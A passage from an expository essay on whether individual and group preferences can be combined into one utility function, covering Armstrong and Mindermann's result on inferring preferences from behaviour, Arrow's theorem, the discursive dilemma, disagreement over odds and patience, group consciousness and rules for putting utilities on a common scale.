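Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that, without further assumptions, a planner who watched everything people did could not find out which of their choices were mistakes. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns what it wants into behaviour. This second planner is the agent's own decision process, including its mistakes, and is unrelated to the planner who adds up utilities. If π lists what the agent would do in every situation, then an explanation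 is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

For any behaviour π, any R at all belongs to some such pair, because we can choose a p that makes exactly the mistakes needed to get from R to π. Suppose Bob always takes a strawberry rather than a coconut. Three very different explanations fit:

| How Bob decides | What he wants | What he takes |
|---|---|---|
| He picks what he wants most | A strawberry | A strawberry |
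| He picks what he wants least | A coconut | A strawberry |
| He picks strawberries out of habit | Neither | A strawberry |

Asking Bob doesn't help, because his answers are behaviour too. If he decides in the second way, he'll also say he wants the strawberry.

The last two explanations seem contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler explanations, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies an explanation. A program that describes everything Bob does needs only a few more lines to specify that he wants to do exactly that, or that he wants nothing and does it anyway. Both explanations are therefore nearly as short as any explanation can be. A realistic explanation has to include both what Bob wants and how he goes wrong, which is more than we need to predict his behaviour, so it will probably be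 longer.

The second explanation is about as short as the first. It replaces R with −R and has Bob aim for the lowest value instead of the highest, which leaves his behaviour the same. Davidson used rescaled utilities to argue that we can't infer from Bob's choices how much his preferences should count. If we also allow for mistakes, we can't infer from his choices whether a strawberry is good or bad for him.

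People avoid this problem when they interpret each other by making assumptions, much as Davidson said they must. We might assume that Bob is usually competent at picking fruit but bad at judging small probabilities. That is sensible, but we can't establish it by watching him. Two planners with different assumptions about where people go wrong could see the same behaviour and end up with different corrected utility functions.

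### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong describes his own way around the problem in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He doesn't trust behaviour because some of it has no preference behind it. For example, newly hatched turtles crawl towards the light by instinct, because the sea used to be brighter than the land, and would go the wrong way on a beach with street lamps. He also thinks people's statements about what they want can be wrong. Instead, he looks for preferences in the mental models people use to imagine outcomes and label them good or bad.

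Someone planning to see a film may imagine going alone and going with a friend, and think going with the friend would be better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. It compares two versions of a small part of the world, and we can't infer from it what the person would want in every circumstance. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), the philosopher Johanna Thoma similarly holds that the best answers to some questions about choice will involve mental states in which people evaluate particular aspects of options instead of ranking whole options.

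Armstrong then wants to combine the partial preferences into one utility function. By default, he adds up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. He treats preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only true things, as more fragile, and combines them more smoothly to avoid losing too much of any of them. People also have preferences about their preferences, and these can override the defaults. For example, Giang, a character in a book by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, values seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. The procedure could give that wish some influence.

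The procedure has to reach an answer even when someone's wishes contradict each other, so Armstrong aims for an adequate utility function rather than an ideal one. He tries to write down all the choices that go into it. He thinks a slight change to the procedure should never lead to disaster, and that if it did, something would be wrong with the whole approach.

This is more realistic than assuming that everyone already has a coherent utility function. But other reasonable defaults would give the same person a different function. Adding partial preferences also requires a common unit. Suppose Ann likes the idea of a new road when she pictures her drive to work, but dislikes it when she pictures the wood it would cut through. To add these judgements, someone has to decide how much the better drive matters relative to the damage to the wood, and Ann hasn't compared them in either mental model.

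### Whether reflection leads to one ranking

Harsanyi distinguished a person's actual preferences from her true ones, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were calm enough to choose rationally. He didn't want planners to satisfy every actual preference. Several philosophers have held similar views, and coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI, applies the idea to humanity as a whole.

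Reflection makes some people more coherent. When Allais tried his gambles on the statistician Leonard Savage, Savage's choices violated the independence axiom. Savage later wrote the gambles out as a table of numbered tickets, decided he had made a mistake and changed one of his choices. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against the axiom in 1974, few of those who had violated it changed their minds. In an experiment that Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck published in 2022, people whose choices broke an axiom they had accepted revised the choices more often than they gave up the axiom.

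But becoming coherent isn't the same as finding a ranking that was there all along. Suppose the car buyer goes through her preferences in pairs, and once she has settled two of them, she lets transitivity decide the third. Her ranking then depends on where she starts:

| What she settles first | What transitivity then requires | Her new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A over C | A, B, C |
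| B over C, C over A | B over A | B, C, A |
| C over A, A over B | C over B | C, A, B |

She has the same information and reasons equally well in each case. All three results are coherent, and she may be quite happy with whichever one she reaches.

Learning about different ways of life can have the same effect. In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether anyone could know enough about all the lives open to her to rank them fairly. To know what it is like to live a certain life, she may have to acquire its tastes and concerns, and these affect how she sees the next one. Someone who learns about life in a monastery before life in the army might judge both differently from someone who learns about them in the opposite order.

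In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong also worries about how far reflection could change someone's values. A person who approves of her own values has no further reason to revise them, but by then they may be very different from the ones she started with. Someone might extend her concern from people to mammals, then to fish and insects, and finally decide that human interests hardly matter because there are so many insects. She might approve of every step, even though she would have rejected the final values at the start. Armstrong therefore wants the resulting values to be consistent but also close to the original ones. He would still allow changes that conflict with her original preferences, because some of those preferences may rest on false beliefs.

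Someone also has to choose how close is close enough. A planner could avoid this choice by accepting only the preferences that the person would reach through every reasonable course of reflection. For the car buyer, this leaves the three cars unranked, and the planner could have left them unranked without asking her to reflect.

### One person as several selves

Another way to deal with conflicting preferences is to stop looking for a single set of them. We could treat the car buyer as three selves who care about speed, safety and looks, and add up their utilities:

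| | Speed | Safety | Looks | Total | Total with speed doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The total is coherent whatever units we use, but which car has the highest total depends on the units. With these numbers the cars tie, and doubling any one self's utilities puts that self's favourite ahead.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) applies the same idea to people whose values change over time. His character Aneri can work in conservation or join the police. She values self-direction nearly as much as conformity, and the conservation job would suit these values better. But she knows that police work would make her value conformity more, and that she would then find the job satisfying. Pettigrew supposes that police work would suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present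 ones.

He proposes that people in her position choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose Aneri gives equal weight to her current self and to the self she would become in each job:

| | Current values | Values she would have in the job | Average | Average with the officer's utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
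| Police | 4 | 11 | 7.5 | 13 |

Conservation wins at first, but the police win if we double the future officer's utilities. They also win if we add 6 to her utilities instead, which raises the average to 10.5. Adding a constant matters here because the officer exists only if Aneri joins the police.

In a chapter on whether different selves' utilities can be compared, Pettigrew considers the zero-one rule. Hausman's objection about vivid imaginations applies to this rule even within one life. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards, so that the book would meet her present standards but not her new ones. If the best novel she can imagine gets 1, the same book would score lower after she wrote it. She'll regret her choice whether or not she writes it, so she can't decide by asking which choice her later self would endorse.

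Even with a common unit, someone would have to decide how much each self counts. Blandine wanted to be a musician for years but has recently lost interest in music and wants to study physics. If every year of her life counts equally, it might follow that she should join a band even though she no longer wants to. Giving all the weight to future selves also has problems. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and prefer that child to any other she could have had, but few people would think this a good reason for her not to wait.

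Comparing one's own selves may still be easier than comparing strangers. Pivato pointed out that people compare their past and future selves all the time, and Aneri's two selves would share a body and many memories. She is also the one who has to live with the decision, so it may be acceptable for her to choose the weights. A planner who wants to add her utility to everyone else's has to choose the weights for her, and then decide how much Aneri as a whole counts compared with Bob.

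## Whether a group can have a coherent utility function

A planner who averages over Aneri's selves treats her as a small group. Families, firms and states are larger groups, and people often talk about what a firm wants or a state intends. A group agent is a collective that we treat as having beliefs and preferences of its own. It can have a utility function only if its preferences are coherent, and having coherent members doesn't guarantee that.

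### Majority rule

Ann, Bob and Cat want to go on holiday together, and they rank three cities as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
| Bob | Bangkok | Cardiff | Amsterdam |
| Cat | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Bangkok |

Ann, Bob and Cat vote on two cities at a time. Ann and Cat prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok, Ann and Bob prefer Bangkok to Cardiff, and Bob and Cat prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. The group therefore has a preference cycle, although each member's ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

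The result now depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the order can pick the destination. If the friends choose between Amsterdam and Bangkok first and then compare the winner with Cardiff, they go to Cardiff. Starting with Bangkok and Cardiff sends them to Amsterdam, and starting with Cardiff and Amsterdam sends them to Bangkok.

A travel agent could exploit them much as the dean exploited the professor. If they hold tickets to Bangkok and each pay $20 for every change of city, majorities will vote to switch to Amsterdam, then to Cardiff and then back to Bangkok. Each person will have paid $60 to end up with the original ticket, which nobody would have done on their own.

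Cycles like this may be uncommon. Each of the three friends has six possible rankings without ties, and only 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, a cycle would occur about 6% of the time.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any other rule for combining rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form:

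- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever complete and transitive rankings people have. For three people and three cities, that means 2,197 combinations if we allow ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties. Majority rule fails this condition.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
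- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options.

The Borda count, for example, fails the last one. It gives each person's first choice 2 points, the second choice 1 and the third choice 0, so the three cities tie at 3 points each. If Ann and Cat move Bangkok to the top of their rankings and Bob moves it to the bottom, Cardiff still has 3 points, but Amsterdam drops to 2. The group now prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, although nobody has changed their mind about those two cities.

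One way to escape the theorem is to weaken the social ordering condition. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties needn't be, any rule that meets the other conditions gives power to an oligarchy. The group adopts every strict preference that all the oligarchs share, and never reverses a strict preference that any of them holds. If everybody is an oligarch, one dissenter is enough to make two options tie, so the friends would rank all three cities equally.

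A planner who can compare utilities between people has a better way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, as List pointed out, because the rules Arrow considered use only rankings. If Ann cares much more than the others about where they go, a planner who adds utilities can take that into account.

Rankings of options are hard to combine, and so are many other relations. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) generalises Arrow's theorem to these relations, including rankings of how plausible different conclusions are.

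### Judgements that don't fit together

A group that chooses by expected utility needs beliefs as well as tastes, and majority voting can make its beliefs inconsistent. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) describes an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They all think they should do this only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

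| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee is consistent, but as a group they accept all three reasons for giving up the pay rise and unanimously refuse to give it up. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges.

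List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts every combination of rational individual judgements, treats all members alike, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. Then it can't guarantee that the group's judgements are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. The theorem covers any group of two or more members that has to judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

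A group can't avoid the problem by taking one question at a time, because its earlier answers constrain later ones. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it has ruled out borrowing, it must cut other spending to be consistent, but in September a majority might oppose those cuts.

In practice, groups drop one of the conditions. The employees could vote only on the three reasons and let the conclusion follow, but they would then give up the pay rise although every one of them opposed this. Or they could vote only on the conclusion and keep the rise, but the company would then have no agreed reasons to guide later decisions.

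Many companies let their directors settle such conflicts. This makes the company as coherent as its directors are, but other members no longer have an equal say. Alternatively, a group facing four questions could adopt only answers that more than three quarters of its members support. Fewer than a quarter of the members then reject each answer, so at least one person accepts all four, and the answers must be consistent. But the three employees would agree only on keeping the pay rise and would have no collective view on the danger, the guard or the cost.

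Majority voting sometimes gives a group consistent judgements without any special procedure. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, and because that person's judgements are consistent, the group's are too. Discussion may bring a group closer to this pattern, but it is not guaranteed to.

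### When members disagree about the odds

A group's utility function can be a weighted sum of its members' functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but only if the members agree on the odds. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to him, and both prefer to fight.

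One of them will die, however, so the sum of their utilities is −4 whoever wins. Pareto requires the group to prefer the duel, but a planner who adds utilities with equal weights prefers no duel. A planner who shared one gentleman's view of the odds would have to give him about 98% of the weight to favour the duel.

The duel is an example of the conflict in Mongin's proof. He showed that a planner can avoid this conflict only by in effect following a dictator. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had proved a similar result in 1979.

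Letting the group have gaps in its preferences helps less than one might expect. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2026) considers people who take many probabilities seriously but find some more plausible than others. Suppose Ann thinks a 50% chance of rain is the most plausible and Bob thinks 51% is, though neither rules out anything between 30% and 70%. If each also cares about something the other doesn't, a planner who satisfies Pareto must give one of them zero weight.

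Each gentleman agrees to the duel only because he expects the other to die, so Gilboa and colleagues reject the Pareto principle in such cases. They apply it only to choices where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that the group's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' functions, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Without further conditions, some of the weights could be negative. With equal weights, the group gives each gentleman a 50% chance of winning and values the duel at −4.

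Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2012), in *No-Betting Pareto Dominance*, respect more agreements, accepting a shared preference if some single set of probabilities could justify it for everyone. The duel still fails this test, because each gentleman would need a chance of winning above five sixths, and they can't both have one. Much like Kurata and Nakamura, they reason that people can be wrong about the odds but not about their own tastes. This contrast is less clear if, as many behavioural economists think, people also make mistakes about what they want.

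*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that even agreement about the odds can be misleading. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors. Ann knows it isn't behind the first, and Bob knows it isn't behind the second. Each gives the third door a 50% chance, so both are indifferent to an even bet on it. The restricted Pareto principle makes the group indifferent too. But if Ann and Bob shared what they know, they would realize that the prize is behind the third door and that the bet is certain to win.

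### When members differ in patience

Suppose Ann and Bob run a household together and share everything equally. For each period that they have to wait, Ann multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.9 and Bob by 0.5. The household goes by the average of their valuations:

| | Ann | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 in period 1 | 12.6 | 7 | 9.8 |
| 10 in period 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
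| 14 in period 2 | 11.34 | 3.5 | 7.42 |

The household chooses 10 now over 14 in period 1, but it plans to pass up 10 in period 1 for 14 in period 2. When period 1 arrives, it faces the same choice as at the start and takes the 10. Ann would always wait and Bob never would, so neither changes their mind. The household changes its mind because Bob hardly cares about distant benefits, so Ann's patience dominates its long-range plans.

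*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves that adding utilities always gives a group present bias if its members discount the future at different rates. For example, if their discount factors are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t periods away is 1/(1 + t). Economists often use this formula, called hyperbolic discounting, to describe inconsistent individuals. An economist who averaged the choices of many consistent people could therefore wrongly conclude that they were present-biased.

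Other ways of combining utilities don't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv show that if a group's utility function respects unanimity and treats time consistently, it must follow a single member's preferences. Voting leads to cycles unless the available plans are very limited.

They also asked people in a laboratory to choose plans for others who differed in patience. Three quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about total utility, and the rest also seemed to care about inequality.

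A group can avoid reversing itself if it sticks to the weights in its original plan. When period 1 arrives, Ann and Bob would still compare 7 with 7.42, and they would wait. But the plan multiplies future benefits by 0.9 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob in every period, so Ann's weight relative to Bob's grows by a factor of 1.8 each period. After ten periods, she counts more than 350 times as much as he does, which gives Bob a growing reason to want to renegotiate.

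In the early twentieth century, the economist Irving Fisher described another way a firm may be able to avoid the conflict. Suppose the benefits are sums of money, and Ann and Bob can both borrow and lend at 10% interest. Then $14 next period is worth about $12.73 now. Bob should also want the firm to wait for it, because he can borrow against his share. Citizens who disagree about how much to spend on a clean river cannot use this solution, because none of them can borrow next year's clean water.

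### Fairness and coherence

Some critics don't think that groups should be coherent. In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had taken a standard for individual choice and applied it to groups. Arrow later gave a different reason for requiring transitivity, which was that a group's final choice shouldn't depend on the path it takes to get there. In the holiday example, the choice depends on the order of the votes. That is a good reason to avoid cycles. The travel agent example gives another, since all three friends end up worse off.

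Neither reason gives much support to independence, which the economist Peter Diamond criticised in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob both need the only dose of a medicine, and giving it to either would be equally good. A coin toss gives an even chance of two equally good outcomes, so by independence it is as good as giving the dose to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. He accepted independence for individuals, who may care only about outcomes, but not for society, where how the choice is made also matters.

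Someone who agrees with Diamond can still have complete and transitive preferences. For example, they could rank lotteries by multiplying Ann's chance of getting the medicine by Bob's. The coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and giving the dose to either of them outright scores 0. This ranking also respects Pareto, because a better chance for both raises the product.

The economist Mark Machina discussed a mother who has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Once the coin has landed in her daughter's favour, she faces the same choice again. If she always prefers to toss, neither child ever gets the treat. Machina's reply to this problem was that she should remember that her son has already had his chance. Gustafsson's objection to Thornley's policy would apply to this reply too.

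Harsanyi rejected Diamond's view. He thought that people who decide on behalf of others should, if anything, follow higher standards of rationality than they do in their private lives. But his reply assumes that a fair procedure has no value in itself, which is what Diamond disputed.

Broome's method of describing outcomes more finely may let the planner prefer the toss and still satisfy independence. Losing without ever having had a chance might be worse for Bob than losing a fair toss. If getting the medicine adds 1 to a person's utility and the unfairness lowers Bob's by 0.1, total utility is 0.9 when Ann is given the dose outright and 1 with the toss. But this makes fairness matter only through its effect on Bob, and Diamond might say that the toss would be better even if Bob never found out about it and didn't care.

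### Adding up groups instead of people

Even if every group were coherent, a planner who added up groups instead of people could get a different answer. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) studies voting in which the same rule first combines people's preferences within each district and then combines the districts, giving each as many votes as it has members. Ideally, the result wouldn't depend on where the district boundaries are.

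The zero-one rule doesn't meet this standard. Suppose Ann now likes Amsterdam best, Bangkok next and Cardiff least, Cat has the opposite ranking, and Bob doesn't care where they go:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total for three separate people | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total if Ann and Bob form a district | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
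| Total if Bob and Cat form a district | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Bob has no preference. If he and Ann form a district, the district has Ann's preferences and two votes, so Amsterdam wins. If he forms a district with Cat instead, Cardiff wins. The outcome therefore depends on where Bob lives.

Mori proves that no rule can make boundaries irrelevant while also respecting unanimous strict preferences, treating people equally and treating options equally. The proof assumes that there are at least three options and that people have von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences.

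A stronger form of Pareto conflicts with irrelevant boundaries even without the two equality conditions. It requires a group to share any preference that one member has and nobody opposes. Bob is indifferent, so a district of Ann and Bob must adopt Ann's preferences, which gives her side two votes against Cat's one. If Ann and Cat form a district instead, they reach some compromise, which becomes the final result because Bob doesn't oppose it. If boundaries don't matter, these two results must be the same, so two votes for Ann's preferences have no more effect than one. The rule must therefore ignore how many people share a preference, and Mori shows that even such rules fail once there are three options.

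These results assume that utilities aren't comparable between people. If Ann's, Bob's and Cat's utilities share a unit, each district can report its members' total utility for each city without rescaling it. Ann and Bob's district then reports 1, 0.5 and 0, and adding Cat's numbers gives the same three-way tie as before. But a planner who knows only a district's preferences can't do this, because a district's preferences, like a person's, don't fix a unit.

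### Counting members twice

A planner who counts groups as well as their members has a different problem. Suppose Ann and Bob form a club whose utility function is the sum of theirs. If the club has its own term, the total for the three friends is

u_A + u_B + u_C + (u_A + u_B) = 2u_A + 2u_B + u_C

Ann and Bob now count twice as much as Cat, and they could increase their weight by founding more clubs. If every possible combination of people counted as a group, everyone would belong to equally many groups and the extra weight would cancel out. Real groups aren't spread so evenly, and rich people can probably form companies more easily than poor people.

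Oesterheld's proposal might count people twice in this way, because it assigns goals to physical structures without first specifying which of them are separate agents. A firm's behaviour may fit a goal about as well as an animal's does.

Excluding groups doesn't remove all double counting. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that it also happens when people have preferences about what others get. If Ann's parents want her to have the banana, and the planner counts their preference too, Ann's interests get extra weight because other people care about her.

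A group's preferences can differ from those of its members. The company that votes only on reasons decides to give up the pay rise, although every employee opposes it. Including the company's preference in W would add a preference that nobody at the company has, so it wouldn't count anyone twice. But it is hard to see why that preference should count unless the company itself can benefit or suffer.

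### Whether a group could be conscious

A sum over conscious beings should include a term for the company only if it has experiences of its own. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined connecting the people of China by radio so that each did the job of one neuron and together they worked like a brain. According to functionalism, having a mind depends on how a system's parts interact and not on what they are made of, so this system should be conscious. Block found that very hard to believe and used the example to argue against functionalism.

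Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism, the view that everything is physical, is true, the United States is probably conscious. The country takes in information, keeps track of its own condition, responds to threats and pursues goals in a coordinated way. Materialists usually accept such features as signs of consciousness in animals, and would probably accept them in strange-looking aliens. Schwitzgebel suggests that we treat the United States differently mainly because we are used to conscious beings that are compact and have a skin.

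A sceptic can weaken the evidence from the United States' behaviour by arguing that its citizens' minds already explain everything it does. When a government apologises, someone has written the apology, so the words aren't evidence that the state itself feels regret. But this doesn't show that the state feels nothing, because neurons also explain what people do, and people are still conscious.

In 2018 List offered a tentative argument against group consciousness based on integrated information theory. On this theory, a system's consciousness depends on how much information it has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately. Neurons in a brain are densely connected, while people in a firm exchange relatively little information through speech and writing. The theory also implies that when one system contains another, only the more integrated one can be conscious. A firm made up of conscious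 people would therefore not be conscious. But many researchers reject the theory, and its rule about overlapping systems seems odd, because it implies that if people's brains became connected closely enough, each person would suddenly stop being conscious and only the group would be conscious.

If a group had feelings of its own, they would be separate from its members' feelings, so adding them to the total wouldn't count the members twice. The planner would still have to compare the intensity of the group's feelings with that of a person's, and the similarity assumption helps little with a being so unlike a person. If groups feel nothing, a firm has no term in W, however coherent its preferences are, and its actions matter only through their effects on conscious beings.

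## Whether any common scale is more than a convention

Adding utilities takes a common unit whether the terms belong to people, to one person's selves or to groups. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for constructing one, most of which use nothing except the preferences themselves. A small example shows how the rules can disagree. Ann and Bob both have coherent preferences over four outcomes:

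| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

B is better than C for Ann and equally good for Bob, and nobody prefers D to anything, so the choice is between A and B. Moving from A to B lowers Ann's utility by 0.9 on her scale and raises Bob's by 1 on his. B therefore has the higher total exactly when a unit on Bob's scale counts for more than 0.9 of a unit on Ann's.

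### Rules based on each person's own numbers

The zero-one rule converts each utility u into

(u − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where "lowest" and "highest" are that person's utilities for the worst and best outcomes. Ann's and Bob's numbers already have this form, so B wins by 1.1 to 1. Economists call adding up such utilities relative utilitarianism. Its main attraction is that everyone's scale has the same length, so nobody gets extra weight by claiming unusually strong preferences.

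Sen argued in 1970 that other rules look just as fair. For example, we could set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why a rule should equalise the distance from worst to best and not from average to best. Another option is to equalise the variance, which measures spread as the average squared distance from a person's mean utility. We would do this by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

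| What the rule makes equal for everyone | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best (zero-one) | 1 | **1.1** |
| Distance from average to best | 1.38 | **2.14** |
| Distance from worst to average (equivalent to Sen's example) | **3.64** | 2.36 |
| Average distance between two outcomes | **1.94** | 1.69 |
| Variance | **2.38** | 2.24 |

Equal variance selects A because every outcome is at the top or bottom of Bob's scale. His standard deviation is 0.5 and Ann's is about 0.42, so each of his units counts for less than one of hers.

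The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord tentatively defend equal variance in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about how someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories, but the same mathematics applies to comparing people. They want everyone to have an equal say, and they make this idea precise in two ways. Equal variance follows from reasonable axioms under both definitions, while the zero-one rule does so under only one. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes the idea of an equal say in terms of voting. If people submit their utility functions knowing very little about what the others want, equal variance makes each of them equally likely to change which option wins.

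Hausman thought that the zero-one rule was the only way to compare preferences, and MacAskill and colleagues reply by pointing to their other rules. But most of those rules have the defect that Hausman illustrated with ripe and green bananas. Suppose plan A could be printed in blue or black ink, and we count these as two outcomes. Ann now has two outcomes at the top of her scale, which increases her standard deviation and reduces her weight. Equal variance then picks B, by 2.25 to 2.11. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* examines five such rules and finds that only the zero-one rule is unaffected by duplicates. We could avoid the problem by splitting a single share of probability between the two versions of A, but then someone has to decide how probable each outcome is.

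The zero-one rule is sensitive to extreme outcomes instead. If we add an outcome E worth −1 to Bob and 0 to Ann, Bob's scale runs from −1 to 1. The rule then halves his unit, and A wins by 1.5 to 1.1. Bob loses out because of a terrible possible outcome that nobody was proposing. According to the essay, there is no clear reason why the worst outcome should matter, and counting it would probably invite extortion.

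A planner could ignore bad outcomes when setting the scale. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) develops a measure that scales each person's utilities only over outcomes where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the example, these are A, B and the lotteries between them. Ann's scale then runs from 0 at B to 1 at A, and Bob's runs from 0 at A to 1 at B, so the two outcomes tie.

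### Deriving the zero-one rule from Arrow's conditions

Peitler and Schlag try to go beyond comparing examples by starting from two restrictions in Arrow's theory. Independence of irrelevant alternatives prevents the planner from using people's preferences about unavailable options. Menu independence, which Peitler and Schlag say Arrow assumed without stating, requires that removing an option from the menu never changes the ranking of the others.

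They use an example by the economist David Pearce to argue that these restrictions exclude relevant information. A planner must choose between x and y for five children in a kindergarten. Four of them would get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure, but under x would die a long and terrifying death. If we know only how each child ranks x and y, x looks better by four to one. Outcomes in which one of the first four children dies aren't available, but comparing x and y with them shows how little the extra toy matters. If we assign 0 to death, 1 to getting 1,001 toys and 0.999 to getting 1,000, x has a total of 4 and y a total of nearly 5.

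Peitler and Schlag require the planner to be coherent, to respect Pareto and to treat people alike. They then relax one of Arrow's two restrictions at a time. An option is "comparable" to some others if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over them, though the lottery can differ between people. In one version, removing a comparable option from the menu can't change the ranking of the rest. This leads to a sum of utilities, with each person's utility scaled from zero to one over the menu. In the other version, preferences about unavailable options may affect the ranking unless those options are comparable to the remaining ones. This leads to a sum of utilities scaled over all possible outcomes instead. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes for n people.

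The four-outcome example shows roughly how the proof works. A is best for Ann and worst for Bob, and C is the reverse. If only A and C are available, a planner who favours no person and no option must be indifferent between them. By Harsanyi's theorem the planner maximises a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, so the weights on their zero-one scales must be equal. Each person finds B and D as good as a lottery over A and C, or one of them for certain. For instance, Ann finds B as good as a 10% chance of A with C otherwise, and Bob finds it as good as C. Adding B and D therefore can't break the tie between A and C, and the weights stay equal.

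Equal variance breaks the tie, because it gives A a total of 2.38 and C a total of 2. Its defenders could say that B and D should make a difference. Two of the four outcomes give Bob everything he wants, while three give Ann little or nothing, so perhaps she should get more weight when she has a chance of something good. Peitler and Schlag's axiom excludes this reasoning, so anyone who finds the reasoning persuasive has a reason to reject the axiom.

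Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived the same rule from other axioms. Their 1999 theorem shows that only the zero-one sum satisfies all of those axioms, but it too requires dropping Arrow's independence condition. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) recounts the theorem and studies groups whose members may also disagree about probabilities.

Scaling utilities to the menu can give a very different result from scaling them to everything possible. If x and y are the only options on the menu, the menu version gives each child's favourite 1 and the other option 0, so it picks x and the fifth child dies. With two options, the menu version always amounts to majority rule, so it gives Ann, Bob and Cat the same cycle of holiday cities as before. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every rule of this statistical kind can produce cycles if we scale utilities afresh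 for each menu.

Scaling to each menu can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose three people face three separate yes-or-no decisions, and each decision would give two of them an apple and take three apples from the third. Each passes by two to one, but if a different person loses each time, everyone ends up with one apple fewer. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a similar objection to methods for handling moral uncertainty, including equal variance. These methods can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously.

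Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining, where options that nobody would accept shouldn't affect what is fair. They recommend the wider version for public policy, but someone then has to decide which outcomes count as possible, so Hausman's objection about vivid imaginations applies again. They conclude that "there is no single unifying rule" and warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost anything.

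### One person at different times

Peitler and Schlag also apply the menu version to a person with present bias, treating her self in each period as a separate individual. Suppose she has 100 apples to eat over two days, and her enjoyment each day is the square root of the number she eats that day. On day 1 she weights day 2's enjoyment at 90% of that day's. On day 2 she doesn't care what she ate on day 1.

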